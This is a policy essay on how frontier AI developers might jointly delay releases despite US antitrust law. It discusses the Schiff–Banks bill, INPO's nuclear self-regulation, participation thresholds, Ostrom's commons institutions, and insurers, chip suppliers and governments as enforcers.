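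Fear of antitrust law seems to have prevented some modest cooperation. Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that the Forum's members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Their fear was probably genuine, because they had a strong commercial interest in discussing how to stop competitors from copying their products.

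The article also argues that developers should be allowed to delay releases jointly. A developer can slow distillation by giving only trusted partners access to a new model at first. But if several American companies have comparable models, a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them, so each additional developer makes the precaution easier to defeat. The article recommends a bill that its authors helped to develop.

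The Trump administration has been hostile to the idea. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to shield themselves from competitors. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. The two requests can be consistent, though, because a law could take years to pass and an exemption might let companies coordinate in the meantime.

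Some critics of the industry agree with the administration on this point. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The law professor Zephyr Teachout objected in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies were announcing plans for illegally dangerous products and then demanding immunity from the laws against collusion.

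Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and would benefit from all his proposals. A pause that held every developer in its current position would suit the leader. Developers could weaken this objection by letting laggards and outsiders catch up while the leader waits, as in the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh studied. But the more rivals catch up, the less time a pause gains, so a design that reassures antitrust officials may do less for safety.

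Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities, but welcomed guidance from the agencies. The Chamber quoted seven anonymous answers, which are better evidence of the experts' reasons than of opinion across the profession.

One respondent cited a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications", as the makers of steel conduit tried to do. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to prevent harm. A third thought that agencies could update guidance more easily than Congress could update a law. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have stopped the four subscribers who sued in September.

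### One delay under six legal instruments

Suppose three developers agree not to release a certain class of models, such as those that can carry out cyberattacks unaided, until an independent auditor has cleared them. The table shows how this agreement would fare under each legal instrument.

| Instrument | Who supervises | Would it protect the delay? | Could customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
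| Business review letter | Justice Department, before the delay starts | Only from the Department | Yes |
| Revised agency guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Only from the agencies, and only if the guidelines cover delays | Yes |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Justice Department and FTC receive notice | Probably not | Yes |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | No dedicated supervisor | No | Yes |
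| Bill of July 2026 | Justice Department receives notice and can go to court | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose | Yes, but the companies would have a defence |
| Legal mandate | A regulator or licensed auditors | The companies would need no agreement | Not successfully, for obeying the law |

In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that both often take months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. That might be acceptable for a delay that the three developers planned well in advance. The developers would have a more basic problem with an administration that regards such requests as attempts to shut out competitors. Even with a favourable letter, state attorneys general and customers could still sue.

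Revised guidelines could help more companies at once, but they do not exist yet. On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into whether to replace the guidelines they had withdrawn, and they accepted comments until 24 April. After the July bill appeared, Just Security noted that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security. Experts were still asking for some in November.

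In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, proposed some of the most permissive terms. Under this proposal, the agencies would declare that they will ordinarily not challenge AI companies for joint research, shared infrastructure, safety standards or certain exchanges of information. Even these terms exclude "naked agreements" on price or output. The proposal would readily cover the three developers' work on the auditor's tests, but perhaps not the delay itself. Felstead suggests new guidelines that state when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason.

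The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the current form of the 1984 law, requires courts to judge joint research ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason. Those that notify the government face actual damages instead of triple damages, which would cut the damages in the earlier example of ten million subscribers from $360 million to $120 million. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict what members may sell or what other research they may do, so it would not cover the delay. Its protection for standards bodies covers the organisation but not the companies that take part. The act might therefore protect the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, but not the three companies themselves.

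The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is a useful precedent. In 2014, the agencies said that antitrust law did not prevent companies from legitimately sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained uncertain, and 20 months later Congress put the protection into law. Just Security says the statute may not have changed much about what was legal but made the law far clearer. The Act would let the three developers warn one another of an attack, but not agree on a delay. Congress has struggled to renew even this modest law. In June 2026, ArcaMax reported that its long-term renewal had stalled, partly because of objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

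### The Schiff–Banks bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would protect the delay directly. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. The bill's text, in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), exempts agreements between two or more companies to delay or limit the development, training, release or use of AI. The agreement must serve exclusively to reduce one of six kinds of security risk:

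- theft, copying or development of AI by certain foreign adversaries, in ways that significantly threaten national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above
- unauthorised access to AI that creates one of these risks or benefits a foreign adversary

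The three developers would have to tell the Justice Department about the specific risk and the scope of the delay before starting, but they would not need its approval. If somebody sued, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely for security. Delaying a model that could attack power stations would probably qualify, but a general slowdown to protect jobs would not, because economic disruption is not on the list.

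The sponsors mostly present the bill as a response to Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) calls it a "narrowly tailored" safe harbour, but its protection for delays is broader than that phrase suggests. It is also broader than the protection in an amendment Latta offered in June. That amendment, as published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have protected exchanges of information and assistance to coordinate strategies for delay. The July bill also protects agreements to delay.

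The bill's safeguards also have a gap. A summary from Senator Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists price-fixing, boycotts and the division of markets among the practices that stay illegal. But the clause in the bill that rules these out applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to delays. A plain agreement on prices would still be illegal, because it would not limit the development or use of AI. It is less clear whether it would be illegal for three developers to jointly refuse to supply a company they considered unsafe.

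Developers could still spend years in court, since the exemption is a defence they must prove and not a bar on lawsuits. Plaintiffs would search the developers' records for motives other than safety. If each company had a 10% chance of having written a damaging email about protecting its prices, the chance that at least one had done so would be 27% with three companies and 47% with six. The bill would also not protect them from European law.

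The Justice Department could ask a court to stop a delay even after the companies had proved good faith, if it showed that the delay was likely to increase security risks overall. A government that opposed pacing could argue that a pause would let Chinese developers catch up. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind, so that argument would probably grow stronger the longer the delay lasted.

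For customers, the bill's main weakness is secrecy. The Department would have to withhold the companies' notices from the public, so customers might not know that an agreement existed, let alone whether it had gone on too long. The bill also sets no expiry date for a delay and gives outsiders no right to join. It would be safer if it required approval before a delay began, a public summary of the terms and a fixed end date. Approval would take longer, but the three developers in the example would be waiting for an auditor anyway.

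*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, lists several AI safety groups among the bill's supporters but only one frontier developer, Google. The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105*, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

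### Requiring the delay by law

Congress could instead bar every developer from releasing such a model until an auditor clears it. The three companies would then have no agreement that a court could find illegal, and less reason to meet. The law would also bind American developers that would never have joined an agreement, so they could not win customers by staying out of it. Amodei supported this approach in June, when he called for the government to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

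Lawmakers have proposed several versions. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises a Senate bill that would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they comply with a Department of Energy evaluation programme. The threshold would spare most small companies, which partly answers the worry about moats. But the ban applies to deployment, so a developer might still train a dangerous model and use it internally. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, licensed independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers manage catastrophic risks adequately. They would be judging a company's practices rather than clearing each model.

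In July 2026, members of both chambers of Congress introduced more bills to require testing before deployment and a means of shutting down the most powerful systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If none passes soon, a temporary exemption could let willing developers begin a delay while they lobby together, as the law already allows, for a rule that binds the other developers.

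## What can make cooperation work in a larger group?

A law that bound every developer would make an agreement between them unnecessary, but Congress has not yet passed one. Without such a law, developers must rely on an agreement, and a larger group has more pairs of companies that must deal with each other, more doubt about who will join, more false alarms, and more members tempted to leave the work to others. Utilities, villages and groups of countries have each overcome some of these obstacles.

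### A central body that grades its members

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at one another's plants, because an accident at any of them could turn the public and the government against them all. Every company licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member, according to INPO's own account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The 22 current members would need 231 two-party channels to deal with one another directly, but need only 22 to deal with INPO.

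The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described in 2011 how INPO works. About every two years, a team of around 20 people spends two weeks at each site. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only. INPO grades the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president reads out every grade to the utilities' chief executives in private, and anyone whose site got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. Outsiders are told only which sites earned a 1.

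Each utility therefore learns how well all the others are doing. The White House accord gives AI developers no such information about one another.

Utilities with low grades also pay more for insurance, because the mutual insurer they own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges less to insure sites with better grades. A utility that left INPO would probably lose this coverage, though none has tried leaving. If a member ignores INPO's warnings, INPO can go to the member's board and eventually suspend its membership.

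INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors found pervasive problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. Their concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to reopen the plant, and several executives lost their jobs.

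Safety improved greatly in INPO's first decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counted about 530 unplanned reactor shutdowns in 1985 and reports that the average number had fallen nearly tenfold by 2007. But the NRC was also strengthening its own oversight in this period, and since every utility belonged to INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members. The utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million.

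The NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", which suggests that the regulator did not do all the work of overseeing plants. Both bodies have also failed. In 2001, the NRC prepared an emergency order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. A few months later, workers found that corrosion had made a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. The plant's owner was a member of INPO, whose inspections had not prevented the damage. James Ellis, who had led INPO, called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

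The chemical industry shows what can happen when a central body has weaker powers. The industry started the Responsible Care programme after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In its early years, the programme did not require outside inspections. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* describes research by Andrew King, who found that after the programme began, an accident at one company did less damage to the share prices of others. But the programme did not attract more responsible companies or make its members improve. An AI standards body without inspections could protect its members' reputations without making their models safer.

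To copy INPO, AI developers would need one body that inspects them all and tells each how the others did, backed by a regulator that could stop a developer from training or releasing a model. Embedded evaluators and the planned standards body could become the inspecting body, but no such regulator exists. Developers would also give up more than the utilities did, because most utilities served separate areas, while AI developers compete for the same customers and keep their methods secret. The Deepwater Horizon commission had similar doubts about copying INPO in the oil industry.

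Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor developer to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

### Promises that depend on enough others joining

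An agreement with a minimum-participation clause takes effect only once a set number of parties have joined. Suppose each pause takes 3 from the payoff of the developer that pauses and adds 1 to the payoff of every developer, including that one. The table shows the payoffs for a group of six.

| Developers pausing | Payoff to each that pauses | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
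| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | – |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer gains 2 by racing instead of pausing, whatever the others do. Suppose the six can sign a binding pledge that takes effect only if all of them sign. If the other five have signed, the sixth gets 3 by signing and nothing by refusing, since its refusal cancels the pause. If any of the others has refused, the pledge fails whether or not it signs. Signing is never worse than refusing, so the developers only have to coordinate on signing.

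The clause also reduces the effect of strategic uncertainty, because a developer does not have to slow down until the others have committed too. Once they have, the agreement still needs a way to detect secret breaches.

The threshold must also be credible. A threshold of six is not, because if one developer refuses to sign, the other five would still do better by pausing without it, getting 2 each, than by abandoning the pause. A developer that expects them to do so will refuse and collect 5 instead of 3. A threshold of four is credible because if one of the four drops out, the remaining three gain nothing by pausing. But it lets two of the six race while the others pause. With the same costs and benefits, the credible threshold would still be four in a group of sixteen, so twelve could stay out. The clause therefore does not solve the problem of coalition stability unless the signatories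 can bind themselves to a higher threshold or penalize developers that stay out.

Countries have tried both participation thresholds and penalties for staying out. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after at least 55 countries joined, including developed countries that had produced at least 55% of the developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer also had a threshold, but it restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. The restrictions gave each country a reason to join whether or not it was needed to meet the threshold.

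The threshold for an AI pause should probably name particular developers or set a share of frontier computing power, because a count of signatures could include companies that were not going to train a frontier model anyway. Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably did so comes closest to such a threshold so far, but it does not specify which companies would have to join. A signed pledge would also be an agreement to limit output, which carries antitrust risk.

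### Groups within groups

Olson thought that a large group could act more like a small one if it was a federation of small groups. Members would notice what others in their own group were doing, and each group would send a representative to a central council. Sixteen developers in four groups of four would need 24 channels within the groups and six between their representatives, instead of 120 linking every pair of developers. INPO works this way internationally. It represents American utilities in the World Association of Nuclear Operators and runs one of the association's four regional centres.

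The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found similar structures in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of communities that share water, pastures or forests. Some of these communities have managed their resources for centuries, and a few have thousands of users. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers on each irrigation canal elect an official to run it, and these officials form a court that meets every Thursday to settle disputes over water. The systems that lasted also tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and users who could help change the rules.

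Ostrom also found that penalties in these communities usually started small and increased for repeated or serious offences. In Japanese villages that shared forests and meadows, guards could demand cash or sake from someone they caught breaking the rules, and the village could eventually banish someone who kept breaking them.

Graduated penalties make false alarms less damaging, which matters more as a group grows. At the 5% quarterly error rate used earlier, at least one of six honest developers would look guilty about every 11 months. If the full penalty applied only when the same developer looked guilty two quarters in a row, one of the six would wrongly receive it about every 17 years, assuming that the errors are independent. A real cheat would have an extra quarter before facing the full penalty, so the first warning should at least lead to a closer inspection.

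AI developers could form one group in the United States and another in China, with a council to connect them. Their existing agreements overlap, but no group sends representatives to a higher one. Such a federation would work only if each group could hold its own members to the council's decisions. Ostrom's communities also had two advantages that AI developers lack. They could usually keep outsiders off their land, and many members expected their children to farm it after them, which gave them a strong reason to protect it.

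### Insurers, suppliers and customers

Someone outside the group can also punish a breach by withholding something that developers need. In the example of the six developers, a developer always gains 2 by racing, so a penalty of more than 2 for every breach would make each prefer to pause, even if it expected the others to race. If the penalty followed only half of all breaches, it would have to exceed 4. Neither figure depends on the number of developers, although more developers would require more inspections. The threat works only if developers cannot get the same thing elsewhere and the enforcer is willing to withhold it.

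Insurance could meet these conditions if the law required it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) proposes that the few frontier developers be required to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophic risks. They could not use their own subsidiaries as insurers, and governments would encourage them to form a mutual insurer like the one that covers nuclear plants. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so the proposal would expand the author's own industry.

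The nuclear precedent suggests that shared costs alone are not enough. Trout points out that before Three Mile Island, the operators already had liability insurance, and a 1975 amendment had made them share the cost of any very large accident. Yet they formed INPO only after the accident. Members of a mutual also have less reason to watch each other as the group grows. If three developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $667 million, but with six, each would pay $333 million. An insurer would enforce a pause only if a breach made large claims more likely, and its payouts would be of little use in a disaster that nobody survived.

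Chip suppliers have more direct leverage, because a developer cannot train a frontier model without advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats access to these chips as a key incentive for joining national or international regulation. But a supplier loses sales when it refuses a customer, and Nvidia's chief executive opposed an earlier plan for a public-private standards body. Google also designs its own chips. Cloud companies have a conflict of interest, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft build their own models and have invested in other developers. If several suppliers could serve the same developer, they would have to agree among themselves to refuse it, and so would face the same cooperation problem as the developers.

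Large customers could buy only from developers that pass an inspection. Trout notes that business customers have trouble judging the risks of AI systems on their own, so they would need a trusted certificate. Few customers would probably pay to enforce a pause that kept better models from them. A government could make its contracts conditional on passing an inspection, much as the Deepwater Horizon commission suggested making access to offshore oil conditional on joining a safety institute.

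### States

A government can remove free-riding among the companies it regulates by imposing one rule on all of them. Reliability standards for the American electricity grid were voluntary when a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people. In 2005, Congress made such standards enforceable. The industry-led North American Electric Reliability Corporation still develops them, with oversight from a federal commission. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends this arrangement as a model for AI, along with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, on which Hassabis based his proposal.

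Under such a rule, adding developers would not weaken the others' reasons to comply. Having few developers could even be a disadvantage, because Olson's theory implies that a few large companies can organise against a regulator more easily than many small ones.

Parts of such a system exist in the United States. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* mentions state laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as pre-release model tests that developers arrange with a federal centre. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal for giving much more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how anyone would measure risks, set thresholds or assess developers. It concluded that most of what would make the system function "has yet to be built".

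National rules would be enough for a pause if one country could regulate every frontier developer. Because Chinese developers are close behind American ones, the two governments would have to cooperate, or each would fear that its own rules were helping the other. An agreement between two governments involves fewer parties than one among six companies, and each government could bind developers that would never have signed an agreement themselves. But no court has authority over both governments, and a government can hide a training project more easily than a company can. Any other country with a frontier developer would also have to agree.

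Control over chips could give other countries a reason to join, but it would have little effect on a country that could make enough of its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also estimates that the necessary institutions may take years or decades to build. Developers who expect dangerous capabilities within a year would need an agreement sooner, even if it covered only some of them.
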